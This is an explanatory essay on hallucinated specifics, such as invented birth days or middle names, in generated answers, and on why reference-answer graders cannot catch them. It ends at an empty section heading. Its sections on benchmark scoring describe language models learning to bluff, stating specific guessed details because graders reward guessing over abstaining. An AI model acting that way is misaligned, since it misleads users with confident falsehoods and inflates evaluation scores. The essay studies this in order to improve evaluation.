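# Hallucinated specifics in generated answers, and why reference answers cannot grade them

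## What a reference answer can and cannot settle

A question-answering benchmark is a set of questions with stored answers, which researchers use to measure how often a system answers correctly. The stored answer is called the reference answer, or in many papers the gold answer. A human or automatic grader compares it with the system's answer, called the candidate answer. Most reference answers are short, such as a year, a surname or the name of a town. Language models often write more. For example, a model may give the full date when asked when something happened, or include the author's middle names when asked who wrote a book.

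An added detail is a specific that the candidate answer contains and the reference answer lacks. Many added details are true, but others are hallucinations, meaning fluent content that a model has made up. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, a Google Research paper on grading short answers, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) gave an added middle name and a more precise date as examples of what makes generative systems hard to grade. If the reference answer is "1879" and the candidate gives a full date, a grader can use the reference to check the year but not the day.

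References are this terse partly for historical reasons. *SQuAD* (2016), the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is a benchmark for extractive question answering, in which a system copies its answer from a given passage. For its development and test sets, *SQuAD* collected at least two extra answers per question, asking crowdworkers for the shortest span that answered it. That instruction favours "1879" over "14 March 1879" when the year is enough. The workers still disagreed about how much text to include. When *SQuAD* scored one worker's answers against the others', only 77.0% matched exactly on the test set, and most mismatches came from non-essential phrases, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

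An extractive system that adds a day has at least copied it from the passage. A generative model composes the answer in its own words, with or without a passage. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes the field's move from extractive to generative systems, and one of the models it evaluates, OpenAI's InstructGPT, answered without a passage. In that setting, the day and the month come from what the model retained in training, and the grader has no text to check them against.

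### How the usual graders score an added detail

For example, the question "When was Albert Einstein born?" might have the reference answer "1879" and three candidate answers: "1879", "14 March 1879" (his true date of birth), and "10 March 1879" (false).

The simplest automatic graders compare strings, usually ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Exact match gives 1 if the candidate is identical to a reference and 0 otherwise. Containment gives 1 if the reference appears as an unbroken run of words inside the candidate. Token F1 measures word overlap regardless of order. It combines precision P, the share of the candidate's words that are in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that are in the candidate, as 2PR/(P+R). In the candidate "14 March 1879", one of the three words is in the reference, so P is 1/3. That word is the whole reference, so R is 1 and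 token F1 is 2 × (1/3) ÷ (4/3), or 0.5. The candidate "10 March 1879" also scores 0.5 because it has the same number of words and contains the same reference word.

Names are no easier to check against a reference, though for a different reason. Suppose the question is who wrote *The Hobbit* and the reference is "J. R. R. Tolkien". The initials stand for John Ronald Reuel. A model that writes "John Robert Reuel Tolkien" has invented a middle name that fits the initials.

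| Reference | Candidate | True? | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 1879 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1879 | 14 March 1879 | yes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1879 | 10 March 1879 | no | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| J. R. R. Tolkien | John Ronald Reuel Tolkien | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| J. R. R. Tolkien | John Robert Reuel Tolkien | no | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Containment looks for the reference as an unbroken run of words in the answer, so whether it accepts an added detail depends on where the detail appears. It accepts both dates because they fall outside that run. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives "Lionel Andrés Messi" as a correct answer that exact match rejects when the reference is "Lionel Messi". Containment rejects it too, because the middle name interrupts the run, and it would reject an invented middle name for the same reason.

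These measures are old but still in daily use. *Not One Belief* (October 2026) uses containment as its main scorer, fixed in advance, and acknowledges one known weakness, which is that the answer "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" gets credit when the reference is Hopper. *Causal Memory Policy* (October 2026) reports exact match, token F1 and containment. Papers also differ in what they call these measures. In *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), "exact match" means that the reference appears somewhere in the response, which is containment. By that definition, "10 March 1879" counts as a full exact match.

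Two newer kinds of grader compare meaning. A matching model is a classifier trained to decide whether a candidate can stand in for a reference. Bulian and colleagues released one called BEM (BERT matching), trained on human judgments of whether a candidate conveys at least as much relevant information as the reference and nothing misleading. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade. The judge in *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in models that handle images and text, reads the question, the reference and the raw output and returns "correct" or "incorrect". *Causal Memory Policy* does not use LLM judges, partly because 20 rescorings of the same 50 outputs gave accuracies from 0.30 to 0.38.

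Noise of that kind is a separate problem, and a better judge might fix it. Even a perfectly consistent judge could not use the reference answer "1879" to check the day in "10 March 1879".

### Why the comparison leaves the detail open

One statement entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. Suppose the reference answer is "Einstein was born in 1879". Both "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879", which is true, and "Einstein was born on 10 March 1879", which is false, entail the reference. The reference entails neither date and contradicts neither. The same holds for all 365 dates in 1879, so the reference cannot be used to tell the true date from the 364 false ones.

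A grader that receives only the question, the reference and the candidate can also draw on plausibility and its own knowledge. Plausibility rules out a birthday of 30 February, but it can't distinguish 10 March from 14 March, or Robert from Ronald as a middle name. A person or an LLM judge may know Einstein's birthday and can then judge the day correctly, but from memory, without help from the reference. Graders probably remember less about a minor politician or a provincial footballer. A judge model trained on much the same text as the candidate model may also have the same gaps in its knowledge.

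A correct year may well be evidence, on average, that the day is also correct, because a model that has the year right has perhaps seen a biography with the full date. But the strength of that evidence depends on the model, and the grader can't determine it from the reference answer. A correct year also doesn't help the grader tell which of two answers that share it has the wrong day.

A more detailed reference answer lets a grader check more of a model's answer, but only the details the benchmark's makers recorded. With "14 March 1879" as the reference, the grader can fail "10 March 1879". In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) mention earlier work that stores reference answers at several levels of granularity, such as day, year and century. If a model answers "14 March 1879, at half past eleven in the morning, in Ulm", even the day-level reference can't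 settle whether the time and place are correct.

### Grading by entailment

Yao and Barbosa (2024) built a grader on these relations in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*. They objected that existing graders penalize answers for being more specific or more general than the reference. In their example, the question is where the television show *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed, and the reference is "Oak Island". Exact match rejects both the more specific answer, "On Oak Island, a small island off the coast of Nova Scotia, Canada", and the more general one, "Nova Scotia, Canada".

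The method first uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rewrite the reference and the candidate, each together with the question, as plain statements. GPT-3.5 then takes the two statements as premise and hypothesis, in both orders, and labels each pair "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Yao and Barbosa put a candidate in the superior set if it entails the reference, and in the inferior set if the reference entails it. A candidate in both sets is equivalent to the reference, and one in neither is incorrect. For their main results, they count answers in either set as correct. They also propose partial marks for less informative answers and bonus marks for more informative ones.

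This works well as a general grader. Yao and Barbosa compared its verdicts with the human labels that Wang and colleagues had collected for five answering systems. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google queries, its verdicts matched the labels on 88.1% to 92.5% of answers, depending on the system. String matching matched the labels on 80.3% to 89.7% of answers, and a second human did so on 95.5% to 96.8%.

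Very little of that agreement bears on added details. Only 514 of the 15,045 answers on Natural Questions (3.4%) were classed as entailing the reference without being equivalent to it. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, 168 of 9,690 were. A grader could misjudge all 514 and lose no more than 3.4 percentage points of agreement.

The bonus for a more informative answer assumes that the extra information is true. The procedure doesn't test this, since the entailment prompt contains the two statements and no evidence about the world. "Einstein was born on 10 March 1879" entails the reference, so it goes into the superior set beside the true date. Yao and Barbosa set partial marks by asking GPT-3.5 to write out the reasoning from the reference to the candidate and then rating its difficulty or counting its steps. They tested this only on the less informative answers, and it would not separate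 the two birthdays, because both add the same kind of information to the reference, a day and month. Ranking answers by how much they assert also moves the ones with more room for error to the top, since a claim can never be more probable than something it entails.

Their own validation suggests a possible problem. If the hierarchy is right, human annotators should accept the more specific answers at least as often as the equivalent ones. They did on Natural Questions, with an odds ratio of 1.35. On TriviaQA the ratio was 0.17, so the odds that an annotator accepted a more specific answer were about a sixth of the odds for an equivalent one. The cause could be false details or mistakes GPT-3.5 made in sorting 168 answers, and the ratio alone isn't enough to determine which. The labels are also a crude measure for this purpose, because the annotators were told to judge the direct answer and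 disregard any explanation after it.

Yotkova and colleagues make the same criticism of this line of work, that no earlier scheme explicitly separates a correct answer with valid elaboration from a correct answer with hallucinated content mixed in. Their own scheme has a class for each, "overinclusive-valid" and "overinclusive-invalid". But their proposed metric, CAP, still compares a reference statement with a candidate statement. It scores each direction as the probability of "entailment" plus 0.30 times the probability of "neutral", then weights reference-to-candidate at 0.85 and candidate-to-reference at 0.15. Suppose the reference is "1879", the candidate is "14 March 1879", and the classifier labels both directions correctly with full confidence. Reference-to-candidate is neutral, which scores 0.30, and candidate-to-reference is entailment, which scores 1. The total is 0.85 × 0.30 +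 0.15 × 1 = 0.405, and "10 March 1879" gets the same score. If a real classifier scores the two dates differently, the difference comes from what it has learned about which date is likely.

### Unsupported, false, contradictory, irrelevant

Writers on hallucination often treat four different complaints about an added detail as one. The grader might also have a passage that gives Einstein's birth as "Ulm, 1879".

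"14 March 1879" is then unsupported by the passage, but it is true. This combination is common enough that research on automatic summaries has a name for it, "factual hallucination". *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes a model that correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article it was summarising did not give the year.

"10 March 1879" is also unsupported, and it is false, meaning wrong about the world regardless of what the passage or the reference contains. But an unsupported answer can be true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a text puts the founding of Google in 2001, and a model answers 1998, which contradicts the text but is correct. If the model had copied 2001, its answer would have been fully supported but false. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026)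 concludes that judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging faithfulness requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use.

"14 March 1880" contradicts the reference, so comparing the two catches the error. But the comparison is only as reliable as the reference. Wang and colleagues found reference answers with plain factual errors and kept them in their data. One gives "film" as the answer to whether *Star Wars* was a book or a movie first. A candidate that answers "book" contradicts that reference, but by their account the reference is wrong.

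Finally, "1879, and he played the violin" adds a detail that is true and harmless but irrelevant to the question. A grader may dislike the detail for its length or style without doubting that it is true.

Older evaluations distinguished some of these. In the 2005 round of TREC, a series of retrieval contests run by the US standards institute NIST, systems had to return an answer and a document that supported it. Voorhees and Dang's *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track* lists four possible judgments: incorrect, not supported, not exact and correct. "Not exact" covered a right answer with surplus words. A right year with a wrong day had no label of its own, so an assessor would have had to choose between "incorrect" and "not exact".

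*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) judges each claim as true, false or unknown against a stated source of truth, and counts only false claims as hallucinations. If the reference answer is the only source of truth, the verdict on Einstein's day of birth is "unknown" for both 10 March and 14 March. If the source is the civil register, 14 March is true and 10 March is false.

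### What each blanket policy costs

Benchmarks that cannot check added details use different rules for grading them. The two simplest rules are to accept every added detail that is consistent with the reference, or to reject all added details. The grading errors each rule causes can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Suppose 100 candidate answers agree with the reference but each adds one detail, and an answer with a false detail should fail. Let t be the share of added details that are true. Accepting every answer makes 100 × (1 − t) lenient errors, which are answers that pass but should have failed. Rejecting every answer makes 100 × t strict errors, which are answers that fail but should have passed. If t is 0.9, accepting makes 10 errors and rejecting makes 90. If t is 0.2, accepting makes 80 and rejecting makes 20. The two policies break even at t = 0.5 if both kinds of error matter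 equally. If a lenient error is k times as bad as a strict one, accepting is better only when t exceeds k/(k + 1). For k = 3, perhaps in a medical setting, more than three quarters of the added details would have to be true.

A grader cannot do better by accepting only some of the added details without regard to their truth. If a fraction t of the details are true and the grader accepts a fraction a, its error rate is t(1 − a) + (1 − t)a. This is linear in a, so it is always lowest when the grader accepts all of them or none. Token F1 gives half credit to both Einstein dates, so it is off by half a point on every answer, or 50 points per hundred answers, whatever t is.

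The error looks smaller across a whole benchmark. If 100 answers out of 1,000 carry an added detail and 70 of those details are true, acceptance inflates the score by 3 percentage points and rejection lowers it by 7. Both policies distort comparisons between models more. On such answers, a model with t = 0.9 and a model with t = 0.5 both score 100 out of 100 under acceptance and 0 under rejection, even though the second model invents five times as many details as the first.

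The outcome therefore depends on t, and few studies have measured anything like it. In an early study of summarisation, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled the 2,838 names, dates, places and numbers in 800 news summaries by BART, then one of the leading models. The source articles gave no basis for 862 of these items. The annotators looked them up, on Wikipedia or through Google, and found 441 true, among them the first name "Jean-Claude" in a summary of an article that had only "Mr Juncker". They classed the other 421 as non-factual, including any that they could neither confirm nor refute. That puts t at about 0.51, or somewhat higher if some of the unconfirmed items were true. Accepting all 862 items would have produced 421 errors and rejecting them all 441, about as many as deciding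 by coin toss. The figure comes from one old model and one kind of text, and t could be far higher for a current model answering questions about famous people. Finding out would require checking the details themselves against outside evidence.

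## Sampling studies: how models come to state dates and names they do not know

Outside evidence is the surest check on an added detail, but researchers can also get some evidence by asking the model that produced it the same question many times and comparing the answers. The answers can differ because a language model draws each word from a probability distribution. The model has usually learned the details that stay the same and guessed the ones that vary.

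Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) give an early example in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. In December 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so all three answers had the right year but the wrong day and month. A grader with only the reference answer "1958" could not have marked any of them wrong.

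### A benchmark with answers at several levels

To measure how common this is, Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions with reference answers at several levels of detail. They took questions about people, places and works from an existing benchmark and used Google's PaLM 2-L to write less specific versions of each stored answer, guided by short descriptions from Wikidata. For the author of *The Adding Machine*, the answers are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". The researchers checked the 358 answers to 124 questions by hand and found none that were false, though a few only repeated information from the question, such as "a music label" for a question about a music label.

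GRANOLA accuracy is 1 if the candidate's token F1 with any answer on the list exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Informativeness gives more credit to more specific answers. If the most specific match is the i-th answer on the list, the score is e^(−λ(i − 1)), where λ sets how quickly the credit falls. With λ = 0.5, "Elmer Rice" scores 1, "an American playwright" 0.61 and "a playwright" 0.37.

They also proposed decoding with response aggregation, a way to get coarser answers from a model. It samples several answers, then prompts a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common. The three dates for Bils should give "1958". Majority voting, a more familiar way to combine samples, would have returned one of the wrong dates.

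The researchers graded each method's answers twice, once against the original reference alone and once against the whole list. With ordinary decoding, using the whole list raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models seldom gave the coarse answers on it. With aggregation, it raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. In many cases where the models had seemed ignorant, aggregation produced a correct coarse answer that they did not normally give.

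The 20 points are the difference between two gradings of the same answers, and outright errors fell by less. PaLM 2-M, the smaller of the two models in the study, was wrong on 50% of questions with ordinary decoding and on 35% to 37% with aggregation. Prompting it to say "I don't know" when unsure cut errors by a similar amount, but it then declined to answer about 20% of questions, compared with 7% with aggregation.

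The effect was strongest for obscure subjects. As Wikipedia page views fell, accuracy against the original references dropped steeply, while GRANOLA accuracy under aggregation levelled off. Some of that may be luck, since Yona and colleagues note that coarse answers are easier to guess, as when a model says "Russia" for the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name. Their opening example is a birth date, but none of the benchmark's 16 question types has a date as its answer.

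### Training a model to stop where its answers agree

Aggregation needs many samples for every answer, so in a later experiment, mainly on dates, Ellinger and Groh (2026) tried to train models to give the right level of detail in a single sample (*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*). They used four open models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-9B, Ministral 3 3B and LFM2.5-1.2B). The questions asked for the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 people from Wikipedia's list of vital biographies.

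They sampled 20 answers to each question. A parser converted every date into a calendar value and the coarser values it implies, so that 14 March 1879 also counts as March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century. The training target was the most precise value that at least 16 of the 20 answers shared, or "I don't know" if there was none. They rewrote the model's own answers to state only the target and fine-tuned the model on the result, along with a small amount of GRANOLA-EQ data. They did not use Wikidata's dates to choose the date targets, so each model was trained to state the dates its answers agreed on, whether or not they were true.

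The date questions were about some of the most written-about people in history. In the targets, leaving aside the "I don't know" cases, LFM's answers agreed on a day for about 5% of these questions, Ministral's for 30%, Qwen's for 56% and Gemma's for 59%. LFM's answers most often agreed only on the century.

#### When naming a day pays

Ellinger and Groh score a correct answer by how much uncertainty it removes. They start from a window of 1,000 years. An answer that narrows this to a window of w years scores

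G = ln(1000/w) ÷ ln(1000 × 365)

A correct day scores 1 because it narrows the date to 1/365 of a year. A correct month scores 0.73, a correct year scores 0.54 (ln 1000 ÷ ln 365,000, or 6.91 ÷ 12.81), and a correct century scores 0.18. Any wrong answer scores −1, and no answer scores 0.

Suppose a model is certain of the year and its best guess at the day has probability p of being right. Stating the year earns 0.54. Stating the day earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, which averages 2p − 1. That average is higher than 0.54 only if p is above about 0.77.

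The threshold also holds when the year is uncertain. If the year has probability q of being right, stating it has an expected score of 0.54q − (1 − q), and adding the day raises the expected score only when p/q is above 0.77. This ratio is the chance that the day is right given that the year is. Averaged over many answers, it is t, the share of added details that are true.

A grader that has only the year as its reference and ignores any added day gives the same score to a bare year and to a year with a guessed day, even though the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a benchmark instead stores the full date and requires a match, a bare year gets no credit, so guessing a day can only raise the score. A model tuned on a mixture of the two would do best by always naming a day.

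The experiment also gives a rough value of t for dates. As a comparison, the researchers cut each untrained model's dates back to a single level, chosen afterwards to maximise the score. For three models the best level was the year, which raised accuracy from 38.4% to 74.5% for Ministral, from 50.0% to 83.3% for Gemma and from 61.0% to 84.0% for Qwen. Dividing each model's first figure by its second puts t at about 0.51, 0.60 and 0.73. All three are below 0.77, which fits with the year being the better choice for these models.

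These values are approximate. Some of the original answers gave only a year, which raises the estimate, and answers more precise than Wikidata's date were counted as wrong, which lowers it. Even so, the values suggest that between a quarter and a half of the days and months these models added to a correct year were wrong.

#### Results

On dates, fine-tuning improved all four models on people they had not seen in training. The table multiplies the average score by 100.

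| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after | Score at best single level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 56.0% | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 69.5% | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 70.1% | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 62.6% | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 |

After training, Ministral and Qwen scored well above what they would have by always answering at the best single level of detail. This suggests that they had learned when to give a day, though the interval for Qwen's advantage includes zero. LFM scored about the same either way, and Gemma would have scored higher by always giving only the year. On places, the three smaller models' scores rose and Gemma's fell slightly.

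These gains depend on the penalty for errors, because withholding wrong details brings little benefit when they are not penalized. When Ellinger and Groh rescored the answers with 0 instead of −1 for a wrong answer, Qwen's score on dates fell slightly after training, from 59.0 to 57.0, and all four models did worse on places.

They then tried questions unlike those in training. On 2,654 GRANOLA-EQ questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, accuracy rose by 11 points for Gemma and by 25 to 33 points for the other models. Much of the gain came from coarse answers that the answer list accepts. The researchers also compared answers in pairs, preferring a correct answer to a refusal and a refusal to an error. The untrained Gemma won more often than the trained version under this rule, mainly because training had replaced many of its refusals with wrong answers. On these questions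 and on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, training made all four models' answers coarser more often where the original model had been less confident.

### Facts that appear once in training

Sampling shows that the day varies more than the year, but it does not explain why. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They begin with a test much like the one on Mark Bils, in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates, none of them in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

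Their argument first concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text and have had no further training. It compares writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. A model that seldom wrote falsehoods could do the simpler task as well, by accepting any statement to which it gave a high enough probability. So if the simpler task is impossible, the model must make errors:

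error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses to a question. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364. δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often such statements occur in the training text. The paper calls birthdays arbitrary facts because a learner cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. When a birthday is missing from the training text, the misclassification rate can approach 1/2, in which case the lower bound on the error rate approaches 1.

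The number of birthdays missing from the training text can't be counted directly, but the ones that appear exactly once give an estimate. The share of observations seen only once approximates the chance that the next one will be new, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem guarantees less when the training set is small. Its lower bound on the error rate is the once-only share minus 2/364, δ and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With δ at zero and a once-only share of 20%, the guaranteed error rate is at least about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for a hundred million. By this account, Einstein's birthday is an easy case because it appears many times, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get it wrong.

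The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues argue that dropping either assumption would lead to more errors. The proof also requires the model to be calibrated, which is a more important condition because further training can remove calibration. The result does not show that hallucination is inevitable, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors.

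*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, explains that an earlier version of the theorem also assumed that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. This assumption fits the day of a person's birth better than the year, because a model can often work out the approximate year from the person's career. That may be why the year holds steady across samples while the day changes.

The second half of the argument is that later training doesn't remove the guesses because most benchmarks reward them. These benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded this way. They expect the resulting bluffs to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". As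 a remedy, they propose telling the model a confidence threshold c and deducting c/(1 − c) points for a mistake. Ellinger and Groh's penalty of 1 corresponds to c = 0.5, but their threshold for naming a day is higher, at 0.77, because the model can also earn points by giving the year.

#### Objections

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory gives two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, but does not measure how much each contributes. The paper proposes an experiment to separate the two causes by comparing questions about obscure but real subjects with questions that have no answer.

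A second objection is that even with better scoring rules, models would have to withhold many correct answers to avoid wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which answers to withhold. In their simulation, based on the discrimination typically reported for factual questions, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Better scoring rules would give developers a reason to accept that loss, but would not reduce it. Coarser answers might, since a model can withhold a doubtful day and still give the year.

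However, in its treatment of arbitrary facts, the formal model counts only the exact answer and "I don't know" as valid responses, and leaves out answers like "1958". The theorem therefore explains why a day is likely to be wrong if a language model states one, but not why a language model that could have stopped at 1958 goes on to name a day.

### The pull of the full date

One possible reason, conjectured by Yona, Aharoni and Geva in 2024, is that models sometimes follow a familiar format at the expense of accuracy. Biographies commonly give a full date of birth because the writer has looked it up. A model that imitates biographies learns this format along with the facts, and can give a full date even when it has not learned the correct one.

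Kalai and colleagues are wary of a related idea, that hallucinations come from unlucky openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on", which commit the model to a date. They reply that people also produce one word at a time, and that fitting a model to the distribution of text is enough to cause errors. The statistical account can be right about which date the model gives while the conjecture is right about how complete that date is.

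Some evidence for habit comes from changing the prompt. Ellinger and Groh told the untrained models to answer only at a level of detail they were confident was correct, and to give a broader answer if unsure. On dates, this changed the scores of the three smaller models by less than 4 points out of 100, and Gemma's by 10. The small effect on the smaller models could reflect habit, but it could also mean that they could not tell which details were doubtful. A cleaner test would be to ask "In what year was Mark Bils born?" and see whether the models still give the day. Yona, Aharoni and Geva suggested such rewording as future work.

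Human preferences may strengthen this tendency. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) point out in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that some evaluations instruct human raters and LLM judges to favour more specific answers. If developers train a model on such ratings, and the raters do not check the details, the training rewards the model for adding them.

### Current models, and names

The sampling experiments cover fairly small or old models. In a different kind of study, *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a leading 2026 model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They had it answer 2,280 prompts that call for long factual answers, and split the answers into 11,705 claims. The evidence supported 92.3% of the claims as first written. Their method then replaced doubtful claims with less specific ones or dropped them, and the evidence supported 98.65% of the 11,085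 claims that remained.

About 900 claims in the study lacked support. A selector that always knew what the evidence supported could have replaced about 250 of these with a coarser, supported version, so over-specific claims made up roughly 2% of all claims. The other 650 or so had no supported version. The share of over-specific claims would depend on the prompts and on how well the coarser versions were written, and an unsupported claim may still be true. The study does not give separate figures for dates and names.

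Yona and colleagues (2026) find that most leading models without search tools rarely decline to answer short questions about obscure facts, and so make many errors. They attribute most of the progress on such questions to models knowing more facts, and less to models getting better at recognising what they do not know. If so, models should give fewer wrong details about well-known people but continue to give them about obscure ones.

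Direct evidence on names is scarcer. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal (2023) questioned models, including GPT-4, about the books and articles they had cited. The models often gave inconsistent author lists for invented references and correct lists for real ones. This is the same pattern as with birth dates, but here the whole reference was false. An invented middle name in an otherwise correct name is a smaller error, and possibly harder to catch.

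Names in GRANOLA-EQ are harder for a program to handle than dates. Dates have a fixed order of day, month and year, but the coarser version of a name is a description of the person. Asked who wrote *Henriade*, the untrained LFM answered Jean Racine. After training it answered "a French author", which is true of Voltaire, who wrote it. "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien", "J. R. R. Tolkien" and "Tolkien" all identify one man, and the benchmark has no levels for how much of his name an answer spells out.

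In at least one case, a model apparently completed a familiar name. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering*, report that a model misspelled the name of the American footballer Shaq Thompson, though the name was spelled correctly in the passage it was given. They suggest that it may have been trying to write "Shaquille". For one of their models, 6.2% of answers on Natural Questions and 11.2% on TriviaQA did not appear word for word in the 100 passages it had read. They call all of these hallucinations, but the count would also include correct answers that were worded differently.

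### Answers that agree and are wrong

When a model's samples agree, its answer is stable but may still be false. All 20 of Gemma's answers said the chemist Harold Urey was born in 1898, but he was born in 1893. Ellinger and Groh's method used 1898 as the target, and the trained model left out the doubtful day and month but still answered "1898".

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as self-consistent if the model's single most likely answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as that answer. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. A larger model's mistakes are therefore more likely to be ones that resampling misses.

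They then tested a detector that measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Some of that drop is expected, because the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for showing no variation. But detectors that read the model's internal activations, and so don't rely on resampling, also did worse on them.

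A model's repeated answers can agree even when there is no fact to know. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. A model that similarly favors certain dates or middle names could repeat an invented one often enough for it to look like a known fact.

A second model offers a partial check, because different models tend to be consistently wrong about different things. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues' detector caught more of these errors when they added signals from a second model. But two models that learned the same false date from the same source would still agree.

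## The answer-matching model trained on extracted answers

When an answer adds a wrong day to the right year, the error affects a benchmark score only if the grader accepts the answer. Bulian and colleagues report that their grader, the answer-matching model BEM, generally accepts a generative model's answer when it is more specific than the reference. The likely reasons are how they defined a good answer, which answers they trained BEM on, and what input BEM receives when it grades.

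### The definition of an equivalent answer

The definition takes a question and two answers "contained in a context", which in practice means a paragraph from Wikipedia. The second answer is good in place of the first if it meets two conditions:

1. It has at least the same relevant information as the first and leaves out nothing relevant.
2. It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

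The relation holds in only one direction. In one of the paper's examples, the question is why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, and the reference answer is just "location". A model answered "the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions". Token F1 gives this answer 0.14, but under the definition it deserves full credit because it adds relevant detail. If the longer answer were the reference, "location" would not be a good substitute because it leaves out that detail. Similarly, a full date can replace a bare year, but not the reverse.

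In principle, the second condition excludes false details, since a wrong birthday would mislead the person who asked for it. But the definition assumes that both answers come from the passage, and it does not cover details from elsewhere.

### The ratings

To collect examples, the researchers showed human raters a question, the passage, the reference and a candidate. The raters answered up to four yes/no questions, in this order:

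1. Is the candidate a completely different answer?
2. Would it convey at least the same information as the reference, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

The rating ended when the rater answered "yes" to either of the first two questions. The candidate counted as equivalent if the rater answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. In early rounds, the second question asked only whether the candidate could be used in place of the reference. Raters were often confused about the details, so the researchers wrote the definition into the question. They also noted that a candidate still conveys at least the same information if it adds important information.

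Raters were not asked whether an added detail was true. They could check it against the passage, but they saw the question about misleading additions only after deciding that the answers were not equivalent.

All the candidate answers came from extractive systems. For the training pairs, the researchers split *SQuAD*'s training questions into five parts and trained five copies of the ALBERT model, each on four of the parts. Each copy then answered the questions in the part it had not seen. After the researchers removed answers identical to the reference, raters judged 9,090 pairs, once each. For the evaluation pairs, three other extractive systems (BiDAF, XLNet and Luke) answered *SQuAD*'s development questions. Raters gave 14,170 ratings to the resulting 8,565 pairs.

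There are 23,260 ratings in all. Overall, the raters considered 55% of the non-identical pairs equivalent, so exact match would have rejected more good answers than bad ones. The share was 69.9% in the training pairs. In the evaluation pairs, it ranged from 32% for BiDAF, the oldest of the three systems, to 56% for XLNet.

Many of the equivalent answers were elaborations. Among pairs with a token F1 below 0.3, Bulian and colleagues found candidates that gave the core of the reference and added information an informed person would likely mention. The training data therefore probably contained many added details that raters approved of.

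### Training and the choice of input

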